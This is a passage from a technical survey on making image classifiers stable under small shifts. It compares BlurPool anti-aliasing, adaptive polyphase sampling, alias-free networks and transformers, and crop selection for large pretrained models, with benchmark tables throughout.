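| Tri-3 | 91.4% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| Bin-5 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| Seven values wide | 93.0% | 98.1% | 93.2% | 98.8% |

Without shifted training images, blurring raised both accuracy and consistency. The widest blur alone gave higher consistency (98.1%) than training on shifted images did (96.6%). With shifted training images, blurring still raised consistency but lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.8% to 93.2%. This loss may depend on the network, because a DenseNet trained on shifted images gained consistency under the widest blur without losing accuracy.

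Zhang also let the network adjust the blur weights during training, starting from Tri-3 or Bin-5. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% with Tri-3 and from 98.4% to 97.3% with Bin-5. The usual training objective depends only on the correct label, so it doesn't directly favour filters that keep predictions stable. When Zhang put the seven-value filter before the maximum instead of after it, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.6% and consistency from 98.8% to 98.6%.

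### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Zhang trained on random crops and measured consistency with crop shifts. Every network became steadier with Bin-5, and none became less accurate:

| Network | Accuracy without blur | Accuracy with Bin-5 | Consistency without blur | Consistency with Bin-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 56.58% | 78.18% | 82.51% |
| VGG16 | 71.59% | 72.33% | 88.52% | 90.19% |
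| ResNet-18 | 69.74% | 71.38% | 85.11% | 88.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16% | 77.04% | 89.20% | 91.31% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.92% | 89.81% | 91.74% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43% | 75.03% | 88.81% | 90.39% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88% | 72.50% | 86.50% | 87.79% |

The rise in accuracy surprised Zhang, since blurring discards information. He suggests that blurring acts as regularisation, a constraint that helps a network do well on new pictures. For ResNet-50, the share of shifted pairs with different answers fell from 10.8% to 8.7%, a drop of about a fifth.

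Bin-5 also improved ResNet-50 on both of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmarks. Its mFR fell from 58.0 to 51.2, and its raw average flip probability from 7.9% to 6.9%. Its mCE fell from 76.4 to 73.4, and its raw average error on corrupted images from 60.6% to 58.1%.

Translation improved most, with 22% fewer flips. Rotation and scaling had about 17% fewer and tilt 14% fewer. The other six perturbations appear in both benchmarks, so they allow a direct comparison between errors and flips:

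| Perturbation | Change in error on ImageNet-C | Change in flips on ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −6.4% | −11.8% |
| Shot noise | −6.6% | −12.4% |
| Motion blur | +0.3% | −9.3% |
| Zoom blur | −4.2% | −13.3% |
| Snow | −1.4% | −10.3% |
| Brightness | −1.7% | +4.1% |

Blurring averages out noise, which probably explains why it helps with noise even though nothing in the picture moves. A change in brightness neither moves the picture nor adds fine detail, so there is less reason to expect blurring to help. Brightness flips rose only from 3.03% to 3.15% of comparisons, and Zhang gives no spread between training runs, so the increase could be chance. The motion blur result is more informative because flips fell by 9% while errors hardly changed.

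### The retest by Azulay and Weiss

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss ran their own one-pixel tests on Zhang's Bin-5 networks and called anti-aliasing "only a partial solution". With shrunken, embedded photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions. In the moved-crop test, up to 20% of predictions changed for the pictures least like the training data, while those for typical pictures were stable.

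Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021) later repeated the embedding test in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* and got similar figures. Bin-5 reduced the share of changed answers from 19.8% to 13.9% for ResNet-101 and from 17.7% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121, but made almost no difference for VGG16 (16.1% before, 16.0% after).

These results are compatible with Zhang's. He compared each network with the same network without blur, whereas Azulay and Weiss asked whether a network had become invariant to shifts of any pattern. The plain PyTorch networks flipped on 18% to 20% of embedded photographs, so the fall to 15% is a relative reduction of about a fifth, similar to ResNet-50's on ordinary crops. The flip rate with blur is still higher on embedded photographs than on ordinary crops because it was higher without blur.

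Several causes of flips remain after blurring. Short filters remove only part of the fine detail, ReLU can create it again, and the first strided convolution often has no blur.

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) likewise found that blurring helps less on unfamiliar pictures. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Zhang's three-value blur. Shifts changed 1.8% of the model's predictions on upright pictures but 10.8% on upside-down ones.

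### Filters that adapt to the picture

A fixed filter blurs sharp edges and noise equally. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) instead used a small extra layer to predict a separate filter for each position in the feature map. They also divided the maps into eight groups and predicted different filters for each, because some maps contain edges and others contain broad patches of colour. The weights of every filter are positive and add up to one. A filter with equal weights blurs strongly, while one with nearly all its weight on the central value leaves the map almost unchanged.

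| ResNet-101 version | Filter width | Accuracy | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Fixed blur | 3 | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| Fixed blur | 5 | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive blur | 3 | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive blur | 5 | 78.6% | 92.2% |

Most of the gain in consistency comes from blurring, and adapting the filter mainly improves accuracy. The wider fixed blur raised consistency by 1.2 points without changing accuracy on ImageNet. On video frames, which the network had not trained on, the fixed blur lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 67.0%, while the three-value adaptive blur raised it to 69.9%. The adaptive version took 6.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.3 for the plain network.

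In a smaller test with ResNet-18, Zou and colleagues predicted one filter for the whole image instead of one for each position. Consistency was 78.7%, compared with 79.1% for the network without blur, though accuracy was slightly higher. Like Zhang's experiment with learned weights, this suggests that training for accuracy does not reliably produce a filter that makes predictions more stable.

The 2023 journal version of *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* adds tests on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive filters gave higher accuracy but lower consistency than a fixed blur. With a VGG network, accuracy was 0.4 points higher and consistency 0.4 points lower. With DenseNet-121, accuracy was 1.1 points higher and consistency 0.9 points lower. Zou and colleagues suspect that images only 32 pixels wide contain so little detail that a blur strong enough to prevent aliasing also removes useful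 information.

Hossain and colleagues found more fine detail in the deeper feature maps of three networks, so they let the network learn the strength of each blur but required that strength to increase with depth. They also replaced ReLU with a function that limits large values. It leaves positive values unchanged up to a learned threshold, above which its output rises more and more slowly to a maximum of twice the threshold. With a threshold of 9, an input of 10 becomes 9.95 and every input above about 43 becomes 18. The function acts on one value at a time, so it cannot average neighbours as a blur does, but it can reduce isolated peaks.

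They measured flips on four ImageNet-P perturbations (translation, rotation, tilt and scaling) and errors on 17 ImageNet-C corruptions. The figures are raw averages:

| ResNet-101 version | Clean accuracy | Flips | Error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 77.37% | 6.34% | 61.08% |
| Fixed blur (Bin-5) | 77.40% | 5.24% | 58.48% |
| Adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues | 79.32% | 5.02% | 58.04% |
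| Depth-dependent blur and capped ReLU | 81.45% | 4.15% | 56.36% |

The full method reduced flips by 35% and corruption errors by 8%. It also raised clean accuracy by four points, which is unusually large. Zhang's three filters raised the same network's accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, so part of the four-point gain may come from something other than reduced aliasing.

With ordinary max pooling and no added blur, the new activation function reduced the flip rate on embedded photographs from 20.8% to 10.8%. Under ordinary diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels, the rate fell only from 11.1% to 10.9%. The large drop on embedded photographs supports Azulay and Weiss's view that nonlinear steps matter, at least for unfamiliar pictures, but reducing flips on these photographs does not guarantee a similar reduction on ordinary ones.

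### Where to put the blur

In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) argue that Zhang blurs too early in some places and unnecessarily in others. A wide convolution can learn to blur its own input. ResNet-50's first layer uses filters seven pixels wide, and adding a blur there lowered accuracy. The subsampling shortcuts use filters one value wide, which cannot average neighbours. Adding a fixed three-value blur to those shortcuts alone raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%. Blurring at several selected places gave 77.5%, but blurring every layer gave between 62% and 74%, depending on the filter.

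After the same number of passes through the training pictures, Vasconcelos and colleagues' best network had an mCE of 70.0, compared with 73.4 for Zhang's. When they also used RandAugment, which alters the training pictures at random, adding the blur lowered mCE from 67.4 to 65.5 with equal training time. Blurring seems to help with corruption even when the training pictures are already varied. They did not measure flips, so their results cannot show whether the best places to blur for accuracy on corrupted pictures are also the best for stability.

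Another design replaces part of the blurring with complex wavelets, which are paired wave-shaped filters. According to *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets*, this gives higher accuracy than BlurPool at the same consistency. In the paper's tests of BlurPool, filters three values wide generally gave the best balance between accuracy and consistency.

Recent work on blurring mostly tests the effect of shifts rather than corruption. Singh and colleagues found that the three-value blur raised ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 98.1% and its accuracy from 92.0% to 94.3%, averaged over ten training runs. On CIFAR-100, consistency rose from 84.4% to 90.5%. They did not use ImageNet-C or its CIFAR equivalent.

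### Whether higher accuracy explains the steadier answers

Blurring usually improves accuracy, which could explain some of the fall in flips but, given Zhang's ImageNet results, is unlikely to explain most of it. ResNet-101 without blur is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 with Bin-5 blur (77.4% against 77.0%) but less consistent (89.8% against 91.3%). Blurring ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 0.9 points and consistency by 2.1, whereas doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised accuracy by 1.2 points and consistency by only 0.6.

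*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) similarly finds that consistency rises with accuracy across Zhang's networks, but that ordinary ResNets are less consistent than VGG networks of similar accuracy. Anti-aliased ResNets close this gap, so part of it probably comes from how the two families subsample.

The link with corruption accuracy is harder to judge. In Zhang's ResNet-50, average flips fell by 13% and corruption errors by 4%. Errors on clean pictures also fell by about 4%, so the lower corruption error may largely reflect a better classifier in general. In Hossain and colleagues' ResNet-101, fixed blur left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but corruption errors still fell by 4% and flips under the four kinds of movement by 17%, which suggests that better clean accuracy does not explain the improvement there. Kalita and Singh found that, across 13 models, consistency on clean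 pictures did not help to predict accuracy on unseen corruptions once they accounted for clean accuracy. It did correlate (0.79) with how far a model exceeded the corruption accuracy expected from its clean accuracy.

The benchmarks use different strengths of change, and an error rate near 60% has much less room for a large relative fall than a flip rate near 8%, so the difference between 13% and 4% doesn't measure how separate stability and corruption accuracy are. Cases where one score changes and the other barely does, as with motion blur in Zhang's test, are stronger evidence that they are separate. Blurring before subsampling improves both on average, but the size of one gain poorly predicts the size of the other.

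## Networks built to be exactly shift-invariant

Blurring reduces flips under shifts but cannot rule them out. Other designs provably keep the class scores unchanged under a circular shift. The simplest is a network without subsampling, which Azulay and Weiss proved to be exactly invariant if it ends with global average pooling. However, its layers produce much larger outputs. For a picture 224 pixels wide, one of ResNet-50's last layers would hold about 103 million values (411 megabytes at four bytes per value) instead of about 100,000. Each filter would also cover a much smaller part of the picture, unless the designer spread its weights apart.

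Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić consider this impractical for large networks. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), they still subsample, but choose which values to keep based on the feature map's content.

### Adaptive polyphase sampling

A stride of two can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values of a row. Ordinary networks always keep the same set, whatever the row contains. Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), computes the norm of each set, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and keeps the set with the larger norm. In this example, an eight-value row moves one place to the right and wraps around:

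| | Original row | After a one-place shift |
|---|---|---|
| All eight values | 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5, 1 |
| Odd positions | 1, 2, 3, 1 (squares add up to 15) | 2, 4, 0, 5 (squares add up to 45) |
| Even positions | 4, 0, 5, 2 (squares add up to 45) | 1, 2, 3, 1 (squares add up to 15) |
| Ordinary stride keeps | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 0, 5 |
| APS keeps | 4, 0, 5, 2 | 2, 4, 0, 5 |

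The shift swaps the two sets and may rotate one of them, but neither change affects either set's norm. APS therefore keeps the same four values for both versions of the picture, moved by one place. Later layers cannot undo this match. If the next layer subtracts 3 and applies ReLU, the kept rows become 1, 0, 2, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 2, which both add up to 3. BlurPool's outputs are only similar, so ReLU can enlarge the differences between them. Aliasing still occurs with APS, but it distorts both versions in the same way.

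A two-dimensional map has four possible grids, because the sampling can start on an odd or even row and on an odd or even column. APS takes the norm over all the feature maps in a layer together and uses one grid for all of them. In a ResNet, the shortcut must use the same grid as the main path, or the network would add values from different positions.

The guarantee does not depend on training. Chaman and Dokmanić found perfect consistency even in untrained networks, which are little better than guessing. The rule for choosing a grid has little effect on accuracy, as long as the rule is unaffected by shifts. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was 94.0% accurate when it kept the grid with the largest norm and 93.9% when it kept the one with the smallest.

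There are two small exceptions. The choice between two grids can be inconsistent if their norms are exactly equal, but this affected at most 10 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Maps of odd width are a bigger problem, because circularly shifting them changes the values near the edge of each grid. On CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 30 pixels, which produce such maps, consistency fell to 98.1%.

### Learning which grid to keep

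Choosing the grid with the largest norm is arbitrary. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, instead use a small network to score each grid. The network applies two convolutions and averages the result over all positions, using the same weights for every grid. When a shift swaps the grids, their scores swap with them, so the choice stays the same. If the score is the norm, the method reduces to APS.

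Picking the highest score is a discrete choice, so it provides no gradient for training. During training, the layer therefore outputs a weighted mixture of the grids, with some randomness in the weights, which gradually concentrate on a single grid. Without the randomness, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 93.2% instead of 94.8%.

The learned rule differs greatly from APS. On ImageNet, it picked the grid with the largest norm only 20.6% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from a random choice among four. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues replaced the learned rule with APS in the trained network, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They found no pattern that explained the learned choices.

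The following ImageNet results are for ResNet-18 under circular shifts. These networks were trained without random crops or shifts, so they are less accurate than the ResNet-18s in earlier sections.

| Subsampling | Accuracy | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 64.9% | 80.4% |
| BlurPool, Rect-2 | 67.0% | 84.4% |
| BlurPool, Bin-5 | 66.9% | 87.9% |
| Adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues | 67.6% | 77.2% |
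| APS | 67.1% | 100% |
| APS with Rect-2 | 67.6% | 100% |
| Learned sampling | 67.4% | 100% |
| Learned sampling with Rect-2 | 68.5% | 100% |
| Learned sampling with adaptive blur | 69.1% | 100% |

Learning the rule adds between 0.1 and 0.9 points of accuracy to APS, depending on the blur. It cannot improve APS's consistency, which is already perfect. Adding blur to either method still raises accuracy, because it reduces the aliasing that they leave in place. Compared with the ordinary stride, the adaptive blur raised accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered consistency by 3.2.

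APS improves accuracy much less when the network trains on shifted pictures. With such training on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 was 94.3% accurate and 97.8% consistent. APS with a three-value blur removed the remaining flips, reaching 100% consistency, with almost the same accuracy (94.6%).

Both methods add only milliseconds of computing time. In Chaman and Dokmanić's test, APS raised ResNet-18's time per picture from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds. In ResNet-101 with a three-value blur, a batch of 32 pictures took 69 milliseconds with BlurPool, 78 with APS and 84 with learned sampling. Learned sampling also increased the number of weights by about 1%.

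### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Choosing a grid works only if the shifted picture contains the same pixel values as the original. A half-pixel shift creates new values between the old ones, so none of the new grids matches an old one. Michaeli and colleagues tested this with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. With APS, it kept practically all its predictions under whole-pixel shifts but only 93.2% under half-pixel shifts, where the ordinary version kept 92.0%.

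Their solution, the alias-free convolutional network, treats each feature map as samples of a continuous pattern. If no layer aliases, the samples determine that pattern exactly, and shifting the picture by any distance only moves the pattern. Before each subsampling step, the network applies an ideal filter, which converts the map into a sum of waves with a Fourier transform, deletes every wave too fine for the coarser grid, and converts the result back.

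The nonlinear steps are harder to fix. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which can create arbitrarily fine detail, so no finite grid is fine enough to hold its output. A polynomial creates only a limited amount. Squaring a wave, for example, gives a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency:

cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt)

In general, a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replace the usual activation function with a second-degree polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², and learn its three coefficients separately for each feature map. They apply it in four steps:

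1. Upsample the map to a finer grid by a factor of at least (d + 1)/2.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Delete all waves too fine for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

For a second-degree polynomial, the required upsampling factor is 1.5. If the highest frequency the original grid can hold is 1, the finer grid can hold frequencies up to 1.5. The polynomial produces frequencies up to 2. Those between 1.5 and 2 alias to frequencies between 1 and 1.5, which the third step removes along with everything else above 1. The network upsamples by a factor of 2, which is more than enough.

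The spike example from the section on subsampling shows why the finer grid matters. After an ideal blur and a stride of two, one version of the spike was a single 1, and the other was two values of about 0.64 with smaller values around them. Both versions still add up to 1 if every value is squared, but cubing gives totals of 1 and 0.5. Higher powers therefore need a finer grid even to preserve the total. Squaring needs one too, because later layers depend on the whole map, not just its total.

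Michaeli and colleagues made the changes one at a time and measured their effects on ImageNet:

| ConvNeXt version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| With polynomial activations | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| And ideal filters before subsampling | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| And an extra activation before the first filter | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
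| And alias-free normalisation | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| And upsampling around the activations | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |

ConvNeXt subsamples before its first activation, so the first ideal filter in effect blurred the picture, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Adding an activation before the filter recovered most of the loss. Replacing the usual normalisation with one scale for the whole layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The last row shows that nonlinear steps caused all of the remaining flips, which affected about 3% of pictures. Only upsampling around the activations removed them, and it slightly raised accuracy.

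The alias-free network is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on unshifted pictures but more accurate at the worst shift. Over circular shifts in half-pixel steps, worst-case accuracy was 73.7% for the ordinary network, 79.7% for APS and 81.0% for the alias-free network. When shifts were limited to one pixel but included other fractions of a pixel, APS fell below the ordinary network, at 76.3% against 77.8%, while the alias-free network stayed at 81.0%.

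The larger drawback is computation time. Training on eight graphics processors took 418 hours instead of 84, and each test picture took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. APS took only 93 hours and 1.6 milliseconds. Most of the extra time goes into changing the resolution around every activation. Michaeli and colleagues expect specialised code to make this step considerably faster.

### Shift-equivariant transformers

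Rojas-Gomez and colleagues extended grid selection to transformers in 2023. They worked with four designs that process the picture in stages (Swin, SwinV2, CvT and MViTv2) and changed each part that depends on a fixed grid:

- **Patches.** The network tries every starting point for the patch grid and keeps the set of tokens with the most energy, a measure based on the size of their values.
- **Attention windows.** It places the windows in the same way, so that the same tokens share a window after a shift.
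- **Merging.** Combining neighbouring tokens is equivalent to a convolution with a stride, so APS can replace the stride.
- **Relative positions.** It measures distances around a circle.

The last change is necessary because a table of relative positions also breaks equivariance, as Ding and colleagues point out. In a row of four tokens, the first and last are three places apart. A circular shift by one moves the last token to the front, so the two become neighbours. The step from the last token to the first is one place both before and after the shift if it is counted forwards around the circle.

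On ImageNet, the changes raised Swin-T's consistency under circular shifts from 86.7% to 99.98% and its accuracy from 78.5% to 79.4%. CvT-13's consistency rose from 86.9% to 100%, while its accuracy hardly changed (77.0% to 77.1%). The changes made the four networks process 8% to 20% fewer images per second. Leaving out just one of the changes, whether to patches, windows or merging, reduced Swin's consistency on CIFAR-10 from 100% to between 94.6% and 96.3%.

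These transformers have the same weakness as APS under fractional shifts. Alias-Free ViT (Michaeli and Soudry, October 2025) addresses it by adapting the alias-free approach to XCiT. XCiT creates its tokens with several small strides instead of one stride of 16, so the filter before each stride can be mild and fine detail can still influence the features.

Its attention also suits the purpose. Ordinary attention compares tokens with one another, while XCiT compares whole feature maps. For two maps K and Q, it adds up the products of their values over all positions n:

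Σₙ K(n) Q(n)

If both maps move together, the total stays the same. This holds for fractional shifts too, as long as the maps do not alias. XCiT uses these totals to set the weights for mixing a third group of maps. The weights do not change under a shift and the maps move with the picture, so the output does too.

Michaeli and Soudry removed the position embeddings, which by itself slightly improved accuracy. They kept XCiT's activation function, GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and surrounded it with upsampling and filtering. GELU still causes a little aliasing, so the network is not exactly invariant. When they used polynomial activations throughout instead, consistency was at least 99.6%, but XCiT-Nano's accuracy fell to 65.8%.

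| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy at worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy at worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
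| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The ordinary networks probably do slightly better in the last column because the half-pixel test covers circular shifts of only up to three pixels in each direction, while the whole-pixel test covers up to six. For XCiT-Nano, the alias-free design added 19 points of accuracy at the worst whole-pixel shift and almost nothing on unshifted pictures. But when Michaeli and Soudry trained XCiT-Small from scratch on CIFAR-100, the alias-free version was 83.4% accurate and the ordinary one 85.3%. Training the alias-free XCiT-Small on ImageNet took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the ordinary version.

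### The restriction to circular shifts

All these guarantees require circular shifts, which an ordinary camera does not produce. Michaeli and colleagues note that when an object moves across a uniform background, as in many retinal scans, the result looks the same as a circular shift, and that a panoramic camera turning on its axis produces a true circular shift in the horizontal direction. The benefit is much smaller under crop shifts, where Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' changes raised Swin-T's consistency from 92.4% to 93.2%.

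The guarantee for fractional shifts also assumes that the picture contains no detail too fine for its pixels to represent. Michaeli and colleagues argue that this is realistic for the light reaching a camera's sensor, because the lens opening blurs the finest detail. But the camera's software then applies nonlinear processing, which can violate this assumption.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted pictures

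Exact invariance fixes how a network's answers relate to one another but does not make them correct. Chaman and Dokmanić turned CIFAR-10's test pictures upside down and gave them to three versions of ResNet-18:

| Version | Accuracy on upside-down pictures | Shift consistency on upside-down pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride, trained on shifted pictures | 45.0% | 84.9% |
| BlurPool, Bin-5 | 46.2% | 89.2% |
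| APS | 44.8% | 100% |

All three networks were wrong on more than half of the pictures, but only the APS network never changed its answers. This is strong evidence that stability under shifts can vary separately from accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, though ImageNet-C's corruptions don't include turning a picture upside down.

Michaeli and colleagues used ImageNet-C. For each corrupted picture, they searched for a circular shift of at most one pixel, including fractions down to a seventh, that made the network misclassify it. The alias-free network lost no accuracy to these shifts. Ordinary ConvNeXt and the APS version lost more as the corruption grew stronger, from 5% of their accuracy to as much as 23%. (The paper's text attributes these losses to the alias-free network. This must be a slip, since it contradicts both the proof that this network is shift-invariant and the caption to the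 results.) Invariance learned from training data therefore weakens as pictures degrade, unlike built-in invariance.

This test combines corruption with shifts, so the 23% does not measure how well the alias-free design handles corruption alone. Michaeli and colleagues plot accuracy on unshifted corrupted images for all three networks but do not report the numbers, so the size of any difference is unclear.

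Shift invariance could have only a limited direct effect on ImageNet-P's overall score. Removing all of ResNet-50's flips under translation, and changing nothing else, would lower its mFR by 4.4 points. Bin-5 blurring left most of those flips in place but lowered the mFR by 6.8 points, because it also reduced flips under most of the other perturbations.

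## Small shifts in large pretrained and vision-language models

Exact shift invariance requires a special design, and the proofs so far cover only circular shifts. A competing hypothesis is that a large enough model will learn stability from enough varied images, without a special design. Shifman and Weiss quote Gunasekar's 2022 suggestion that, with extremely large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors" (assumptions built into the design).

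In 2024 they tested this hypothesis on two models trained on far more than ImageNet, OpenCLIP, which learned to match two billion pictures with their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. For comparison, they included ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, all trained in the usual way on ImageNet. They also included the alias-free network, a small ConvNeXt rebuilt to be invariant to circular shifts.

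### Labels and nearest neighbours

Shifman and Weiss shifted the crops of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels. They measured label changes for both a random shift and the worst allowed shift.

Many programs use only the internal representation of a model such as DINOv2, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers for each picture, and never ask for an ImageNet label. To test whether this representation is steady, Shifman and Weiss searched 1,300 pictures of the same class for the one with the most similar representation. If a shift brought up a different picture, they counted a change of nearest neighbour. The results for one-pixel shifts are:

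| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Neighbour changes, random shift | Neighbour changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
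| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

DINOv2 keeps its label after 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts, and the worst such shift changes its label on only 6.6% of pictures. For about 38% of pictures, at least one shift changes the nearest neighbour it retrieves. The paper's abstract gives a rounded figure of approximately 40% for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which refers to the retrieved neighbour at the worst shift but is easy to mistake for a label flip rate.

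A new nearest neighbour can be a minor change, because all 1,300 candidates belong to the same class and two of them may be almost equally similar to the test picture. In one example, DINOv2 retrieved only four different pictures for 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, and all four resembled the photograph. Still, a network can do well on this measure, as the alias-free network's neighbour can be changed on only 10% of pictures. The result also depends on the pictures. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's neighbour 25% of the time.

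DINOv2's confidence can also vary widely without a flip. Shifman and Weiss show that its probability for the correct label can rise and fall sharply as the crop moves sideways by a few pixels. They attribute the regular swings in some of their plots to the model's patch grid.

The three ConvNeXts allow a comparison between the effects of size and design. Going from the small to the large version nearly halved label changes at a random shift, from 3.9% to 2.1%, but reduced worst-case neighbour changes only from 40.8% to 34.4%. The alias-free design reduced worst-case changes to 10.2%, but also lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in this test.

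More training data had no clear effect. ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet alone, did slightly better than DINOv2 on all four measures, although with 1,000 pictures the differences could be due to chance. OpenCLIP's labels changed as often as ResNet-50's, but that comparison is weaker because Shifman and Weiss took OpenCLIP's labels from similar labelled pictures and the other models' labels from a trained classifier.

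Larger shifts cause more changes in every network. The worst shift of up to nine pixels changed DINOv2's label on 15.8% of pictures and its nearest neighbour on 73.1%.

### Choosing the crop by its score

Shifman and Weiss also propose Robust Inference by Crop Selection, a remedy that needs no retraining. It scores every possible smaller crop of the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop, so the same crop gets the same score wherever it lies in the picture.

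Suppose a picture contains six possible crops, A to F, and a one-pixel shift removes A and adds G. If crops A to G score 3, 8, 1, 6, 9, 2 and 5, E has the highest score and is chosen both before and after the shift. The network then receives the same pixels both times, so its label and representation cannot change. The choice differs only if A or G has the highest score of all seven.

The method only requires the score to select the same crop both times, whether or not that crop contains the object, so a fixed but effectively random score is enough. In the example, each of the seven crops is equally likely to score highest, and five of them are in both versions, so the same crop is selected both times with probability 5/7.

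The theorem extends this counting argument to two dimensions and to the worst shift. Let the picture be n pixels wide and the crop k pixels wide, so that there are m = n − k + 1 crop positions in each direction. If shifts of up to Δ pixels are allowed, m + 2Δ positions can appear in some version of the picture, and m − 2Δ appear in every version. The probability that no shift changes the output is therefore at least

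((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))²

Shifman and Weiss used crops 140 pixels wide from pictures 224 pixels wide, which gives m = 85. The bound is (83/87)², or 91.0%, for one-pixel shifts and falls to 42.3% for nine-pixel shifts. Actual stability is usually higher, because a network often gives two different crops the same label.

They tried two scores. One multiplies the crop by a fixed random pattern, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, so it responds to compact regions that stand out. With the random score, the results for one-pixel shifts were:

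| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Neighbour changes at worst shift, before | Neighbour changes at worst shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 73.3% | 40.8% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.1% | 34.4% | 5.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 67.8% | 43.0% | 4.9% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 37.6% | 5.3% |

With the Mexican hat score, DINOv2 had an accuracy of 82.4% and neighbour changes of 4.9%. With either score, the worst shift changed DINOv2's label on only about 1.3% of pictures. DINOv2 lost less than two points of accuracy, while both ConvNeXts lost about five. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the selected crop covers only 39% of the picture's area.

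Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method selects a larger crop, the usual 224 pixels from a 256-pixel picture. But that leaves only 33 positions in each direction, which lowers the guaranteed bound for one-pixel shifts to 78%.

The gain also shrinks for larger shifts. Random shifts of up to nine pixels changed ConvNeXt-L's label 3.7% of the time without crop selection and 3.5% to 3.7% with it. For circular shifts, the crops can wrap around the edges, so every shifted version of the picture contains the same set of crops and the label is guaranteed to stay the same at any distance. DINOv2 still had an accuracy of 83.9% in this setting.

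The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts that leave the shared pixels identical, so it does not extend to noise, recompression or a change in brightness. With the random score, even a tiny difference in pixel values could change the selected crop to a distant one.

### Shifts in models that answer questions

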